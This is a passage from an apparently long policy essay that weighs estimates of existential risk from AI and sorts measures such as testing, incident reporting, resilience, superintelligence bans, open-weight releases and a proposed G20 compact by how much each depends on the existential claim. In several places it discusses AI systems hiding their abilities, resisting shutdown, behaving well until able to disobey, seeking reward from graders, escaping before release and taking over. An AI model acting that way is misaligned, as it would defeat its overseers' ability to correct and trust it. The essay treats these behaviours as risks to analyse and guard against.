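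Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention that the estimates could also be too low, but set this aside because, they argue, those who want to restrict other people's freedom should have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for a legislature, but it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. The lack of a reference class is just as much a problem for an estimate of one in a million.

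### Examining pathways instead

In November 2026, an essay in Breakthrough Journal criticized p(doom) on different grounds. Its two authors have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom, and say this taught them to examine how a disaster would happen and what assumptions lie behind seemingly precise figures. They think AI poses catastrophic risks, mainly through misuse by people, and that the debate focuses far too much on extinction.

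The essay rightly criticizes RAND's study for ruling out extinction by nuclear war but not by powerful greenhouse gases. An AI able to take over enough industry to make the gases could presumably build more warheads too. This inconsistency in RAND's assumptions about the AI's abilities doesn't make extinction less likely. If an AI could build warheads on that scale, extinction by nuclear war would be harder to rule out.

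The essay also says that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable. That is right as advice about what to prevent, but it isn't evidence about whether an existential catastrophe will happen. The proposal to examine pathways is more useful. Carlsmith attempts this with his six premises, and critics can dispute one of them without having an opinion about his final estimate of 5%.

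### What happens without a number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI even if they can't calculate the risk. As AI Impacts puts it, policy decisions are implicitly "big bets on guesses about the future", and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

If a life is valued at $1 million, the $10 billion research programme in the earlier example is worth its cost when the probability of extinction is above 1 in 800. A minister who accepts the assumptions behind that figure but turns the programme down is acting as if the probability were below 1 in 800, even if she says nobody can know it.

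Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good "even if the risk is negligible". Better defences against cyberattacks would pass this test. But a measure whose only benefit was preventing an existential catastrophe would fail it however likely the catastrophe was, just as if the probability had been set to zero.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that they are confident restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, although this is also a prediction about events without precedent. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also make sure that their policies would help if the risk is high.

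A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% differ by a factor of eight, but both are above the 0.125% at which the research programme becomes worthwhile. The difference matters for a worldwide ban that removes half the risk, because the ban is worthwhile only above 1.25%, which lies between the two estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against drastic measures. They add that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and an estimate that nobody can justify is a poor reason to give someone whose work the state has banned.

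Writing a guess down also exposes it to criticism. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends probabilities partly because they let others see who predicts AI progress accurately. It was written by a product manager at Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the site's average estimate in March 2026 as a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

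Anyone using such a figure needs to know what the forecaster assumed people would do. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected engineers to divert it, forecasters would give a low probability of impact, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, a commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some people may give AI a low probability of causing disaster because they expect governments to regulate it, in which case their estimates would be a poor argument against regulation.

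### What the forecasting records show

When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The participants had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

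Other forecasts have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought it would take 27 years before AI was more likely than not to be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In late 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, and a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November.

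These errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses the danger on the grounds that powerful AI is far away. They are much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone. The probability of extinction from AI is the probability that dangerous AI arrives multiplied by the probability that it causes extinction if it does. One superforecaster might reach 0.38% by multiplying 20% by 1.9%, and another by multiplying 1% by 38%. If both became certain that such AI was coming, the first would have to raise the estimate to 1.9% and the second to 38%. The Olympiad result would help correct only the first number in each calculation.

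The tournament's other results are little help in deciding whose extinction estimates to trust. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they do not always underestimate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

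Smaller disasters may eventually provide a better test of the forecasts. The institute's 2026 panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from the loss of 1,000 lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. Its forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. People will be able to score the forecasts of smaller harms, but no physical law connects an accident that kills 50 people with an AI takeover in the way that one connects small asteroids with large ones.

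### What insiders know

Individual statements are even harder to assess than surveys. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two estimates that came out after Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control has no number. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

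Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Some of the estimates are easier to test than others. If humanity survives the next decade, that will fit Hubinger's estimate, which puts survival at about 90% likely. If three years pass without regulation or a slowdown and everyone is still alive, that will be stronger evidence against Williams's estimate. Researchers can also test parts of the argument without waiting for the outcome, as they did when they measured whether training makes models seek reward.

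Insiders see models before the public does, watch training go wrong, and know whether safety work gets enough time and staff. They are therefore well placed to judge Carlsmith's premises about how capable AI will become, how hard its aims are to control, and whether companies will release it anyway. They have less of an advantage in judging whether AI could disempower humanity permanently, which depends on armies, governments, power stations and disease. Talking Points Memo complains that most of them know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to build a deadly virus would probably fail, because the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings must all be right.

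Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their estimates independently, because colleagues who read the same papers and work with the same models tend to make the same mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in parts of the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. If that is true, some people may report higher numbers in public than they would in private.

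### Motives and the marketing charge

Critics have often called such warnings marketing, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Big Technology (2026), a newsletter that regards the probabilities as guesswork, rejects this explanation, arguing that the warnings would be a massive failure as advertising. After the warnings of September 2026, American politicians called for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed to grow quickly and were preparing to sell shares to the public.

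This is good evidence that Coxon and Hubinger were not carrying out a sales plan. It is weaker evidence about the companies' own statements, since an executive can talk about danger in general terms without supporting any rule that would cost money. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI. We can't tell from these estimates whether they believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing or don't take their own numbers seriously.

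Employees who speak out have interests too. Big Technology points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says these do not invalidate the warnings. How much such incentives matter depends on how likely they make someone to warn even without serious danger. Suppose an insider with nothing to gain would speak out 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 20% of the time if it were not. A warning is then three times as likely if the danger is serious. If the prospect of fame raised those figures to 90% and 60%, a warning would be only one and a half times as likely, so it should change a listener's opinion less.

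Motive matters much less when the speaker gives an argument or evidence that others can check. OpenAI has an interest in how people see its models, but other researchers can examine the method Højmark and colleagues used to find that training made a model more inclined to please its grader. The argument that an AI system might resist shutdown to protect its goal is equally good or bad whoever makes it. Trust matters again when companies withhold evidence, as Anthropic did after METR's investigation, because outsiders then have to decide how far to believe the people who saw it.

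## What the existential claim adds to the case for action

One can find out what the existential claim adds by asking whether each measure would be worth taking if AI posed no existential risk. A person who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at zero may still want governments to test AI systems, make companies report accidents and protect hospitals from hackers. If that person thought the chance was 10%, they would probably want all of that and much more.

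The decision rule given earlier compared a measure's cost with the existential risk it removes, but most measures have other effects too. Call the value of those other effects B, the value of any reduction in existential risk E, and the cost C. If B is greater than C, the measure is worth taking whatever one believes about extinction. If B is less than C but B + E is greater than C, the case depends on the existential claim. B and E can also have opposite signs, when a measure reduces one danger and adds to another.

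Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and prevents $4 billion of fraud. If we value a life at $1 million, the rule must also save 6,000 lives in expectation to be worthwhile. It would do that if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 1 in 1.3 million. The existential claim can therefore decide a close case even for someone who thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely, though it is also easy to make up a probability that small.

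### Measures worth taking either way

The case for independent testing does not depend on the existential claim. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications should know whether the model discriminates, without having to rely on the developer's word. Belief in existential risk mainly changes what the testers look for. They would also check whether a model hides its abilities or resists shutdown, and they would want access before the developer used the model internally, since a dangerous system might escape before its release.

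Incident reporting is useful for similar reasons. Regulators and other companies can learn from a break-in or a false police report even if it did little damage. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, compares this with aviation and medicine, where engineers and regulators monitor products continuously and revise the rules as evidence accumulates. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. She argues that legislators can write laws aimed at observable failures without having to judge scenarios about superintelligence.

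Liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, is a good remedy for a wrongful arrest or a leaked medical record. It works badly for the largest dangers, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion. After human extinction, no one could sue. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously therefore has a reason to want rules that apply before harm occurs, as well as liability.

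Defences against pandemics would be worth paying for even without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites a 2019 report that warned of a pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At $2 per person, that is about $16 billion a year worldwide. If such a pandemic had a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 50 million people, and preparation would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the spending would save an average of 50,000 lives a year, at $320,000 each. Yet governments have not carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation.

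They consider cyber defence even more neglected. The insurance market Lloyd's does not cover severe state-backed attacks, because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Governments therefore have a reason unrelated to superintelligence to protect power grids and hospitals, although an AI system trying to seize power might attack the same targets.

### Resilience instead of restriction

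Narayanan and Kapoor would build most of AI policy on such measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep working, and against nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people and organisations have access to powerful AI. Their simplest example is phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. Email providers filter suspicious messages, browsers block fake sites, and companies train their staff. These defences work whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and none of them restricts who can write emails.

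They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Making one requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without controlling AI models.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in 2026 to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify keeping some products off the market. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The techniques are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep products off the market would have to license releases, then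 restrict published models, and perhaps eventually control the movement of researchers. If the controls failed anyway, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies by executive order. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, they may be forced into harsher, less effective measures.

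Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for misuse, because a human attacker still needs a laboratory or a way into a network. People can also support their programme for different reasons. They doubt that experts will ever agree on how dangerous AI is, so they propose a coalition around measures that help however dangerous it turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, research on risks and more technical expertise in government.

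Such agreement is possible even between people with very different forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) for the magazine Asterisk with Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. They all agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, that companies should be open about their models and accept independent audits, and that nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026 that there had been no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

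Some people on the safety side also want a broader base. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes a technical community preoccupied with existential risk for raising the alarm before building a coalition with wide appeal. Others worry about conflating different problems. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that keeping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks lend fairly are different projects and need different names. That is sensible and compatible with a coalition, since people can vote for the same law while using different names for their reasons.

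### When there is no second attempt

Resilience depends on people surviving a failure and learning from it. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when the early internet worms appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and for a while attackers had a huge advantage. The damage ran to billions of dollars, but engineers were still there to repair it and improve the defences. They would not have that opportunity after a permanent AI takeover.

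Suppose a society's defences stop 99% of attempts to break them. That is very good protection against ordinary attacks, because people can repair the damage from the hundredth and close the gap it came through. If one success would be permanent, however, ten independent attempts carry a risk of

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or almost 10%, of losing everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor have two answers. The first is that a dangerous system would fail earlier, in a less important job. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This answer works for a system that misunderstands its instructions, but not for one that understands them and behaves well only until it is strong enough to disobey. Their second answer is that such deception is an engineering problem,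 and that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. So far the engineering is not good enough to rely on. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a November 2026 letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute finds "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

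Their other answer is that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations later settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to classifying risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports that objection, because astronomers treated the 2% as a reason to look harder, and they had seven years to do so. Waiting for better evidence is safe only if the evidence will arrive early enough to act on, and nobody knows whether it will with AI.

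Resilience would still help against an AI takeover, since better-defended networks and laboratories would make one harder. But if the loss would be permanent, there is also reason to adopt measures that stop people from building an uncontrollable system in the first place. The argument that it would be permanent is stronger for systems that no longer need human workers than for those that do.

### Measures that need the existential claim

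Stopping work on superintelligence is the clearest example. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls for an international prohibition and a British law making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, mainly because of the risk of human extinction. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting an American ban in September 2026, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on the technology.

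Mass unemployment is another reason to slow AI down, but governments could address it with taxes, benefits and retraining while still letting people have the cures and cheaper goods that better AI might bring. Imprisoning researchers to prevent it would seem excessive. Even a sceptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible has a reason to oppose a ban on it, because somebody would have to monitor data centres and decide which research was too close to the line, all to prevent something that was never going to happen.

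Very large economic sacrifices are also usually hard to justify without the existential claim, though the risk of a global catastrophe could sometimes be enough. The worldwide ban discussed earlier would cost about $50 trillion. If each life is valued at $1 million, the ban would justify that cost if it were certain to prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill 50 million people. If the pandemic had only a 10% chance of happening, it would have to be one that would kill 500 million. Screening DNA orders would reduce the same danger for far less money, so someone worried only about pandemics has little reason to choose the ban.

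### Measures on which the concerns conflict

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run and alter it. Outside researchers can then study it for bias, small companies can build on it without depending on a few large ones, and a hospital can use it to find security flaws in its own network. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. If a model could help someone cause an irreversible catastrophe, even a single release might be too dangerous.

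In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Ramez Naam argues for spreading AI as widely as possible because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He doubts that AI progress will run away, but he told his interviewers that he would change his mind if he really believed a model could by itself pose a material extinction risk. His answer shows how much of the disagreement over open models depends on the existential premise. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar concession. They list open releases among the measures that would help if AI develops gradually but might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend these measures cautiously, with a readiness to change course.

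The conflict over open models is not simply between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms. Victims of deepfake pornography may want restrictions because open models can be used to make it. Anthropic warns forcefully about extreme risks, but the software developer Simon Willison quotes it as saying that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Even people who care only about existential risk disagree about whether concentrating advanced AI in a few hands would reduce it, depending on whether they worry more about a rogue AI or about the people who control it. With fewer developers, governments would have less to monitor, and an agreement to stop would be easier to keep. If two companies each had an 80% chance of holding back, both would do so 64% of the time, compared with 33% for all five companies in the earlier example. But concentration would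 also make it easier for one company or government to take power and keep it forever, which is also an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentration leaves safety research to the few people with access, and that one flaw in a model everybody uses would expose everybody at once.

### Agreeing without the same reasons

Before ChatGPT existed, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the subject into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. Methods for understanding today's systems may help with more powerful ones, and the rules and institutions people create now will affect how they deal with later dangers. Blake Richards and his co-authors, who think extinction by AI extremely unlikely, reach the compatible conclusion in Noema that researchers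 can reduce existential risk by working on pressing problems, without making that risk a global priority.

This works where progress on one problem also helps with the other. Better tools for seeing why a model made a decision, for example, are useful both to a rejected job applicant and to someone checking the model for a hidden aim. With open-weight models, however, progress on one problem can worsen the other.

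Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, argue that people can cooperate on AI policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that people can agree to protect an endangered species while disagreeing about why it matters. Similarly, two members of parliament might both vote for audits of AI models, one to expose discrimination and the other to expose deception, without either having to persuade the other.

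The disagreement returns when somebody has to carry out the policy. The new auditor must decide how many of its staff will test for discrimination and how many for deception, which the law's supporters never settled. They may also disagree when the policy becomes more burdensome. A member who wanted audits because of discrimination might accept a month's delay to a product but not a year's. Such agreements are best suited to measures that impose little burden and serve both purposes without much adjustment.

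Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want people to assess a risk separately from the politics of risk, which includes who gains from drawing attention to it. They accept that people will still disagree about probabilities, but warn that without a better discussion society could manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. Their advice would improve many exchanges since 2023 in which people answered a claim about AI by describing the motives of whoever made it. It is hardest to follow when a company with an interest in the outcome also holds the evidence, because outsiders then can't assess the risk without judging the company. Two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether to protect those already suffering or to reduce the largest danger.

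### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies warned in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Figures quoted by Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared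 with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The statement never mentions extinction. Zvi would have preferred it to be more explicit, but thinks this omission was one of its strengths because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The signatories did emphasize different concerns. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate "to survive", while Dawn Song of Meta stressed the ability of AI agents to find and exploit flaws in software. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction. Supporting the same statement for different reasons is very close to what Stix and Maas proposed.

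The request can be justified without the existential claim. It is for the ability to slow down, which costs little compared with slowing down, and governments might want that ability if AI-driven cyberattacks were overwhelming hospitals and banks. The think tank IFP has turned the request into specific recommendations, including that the United States and China jointly prepare ways to verify each other's compliance. In the same set of recommendations, IFP also calls on Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America, so it is evidently possible to want the ability to slow down without wanting to use it now.

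Two parts depend more on the existential claim. One is the choice to target automated AI research, which is especially worrying if it could lead to systems nobody can control. Someone concerned about fraud or bias would rather restrict the sale of finished products. The other is any decision to hold back all frontier development for years, which would be very expensive. The signatories have not agreed on what would justify that, and their coalition may well split when the question comes up. By September, Amodei had gone further and called for a slower pace, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the prospect of AI that improves itself.

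### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, each of which has some justification apart from existential risk.

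| Guardrail | Reason without existential risk | What existential risk adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice faults and step in | Faulty agents already damage other people's systems | Control has to work even on systems that hide or resist |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents | Victims and regulators need to know what happened | Small failures may be the only warning before a permanent one |
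| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Companies have an interest in overlooking faults | Checks have to begin before release, during development |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Medical research, fraud and cyberattacks | Some misuse could have permanent effects |

The case for Burnham's domestic measures depends even less on the existential claim. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack that he said AI tools had enabled. His government plans tougher security rules for health, energy and water services, and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

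The word "always" is harder to justify on ordinary safety grounds. People let machines act without asking first when that works better, as with a car's automatic emergency brakes. A rule against ever giving up control makes most sense if some losses of control would be permanent. Burnham's warning about AI that improves itself without human direction rests on the same concern, though the institute whose advice he relied on was "highly uncertain" that AI would outrun human control. Burnham also made a democratic argument when he said that elected governments should shape AI's future. That argument would apply even if AI systems governed kindly and competently. But human control does not guarantee democracy, because a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would also meet that requirement, and the compact as announced does little to address that danger.

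IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, which is late if the danger is as close as some insiders believe. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. The United States, the most important country, also might not sign. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed international guardrails in September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

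An American refusal to join would damage some parts of the compact much more than others. Countries that require incident reports and audits would still benefit from them. But a limit on self-improving AI would achieve little if it did not bind the United States, where most of the leading companies operate.
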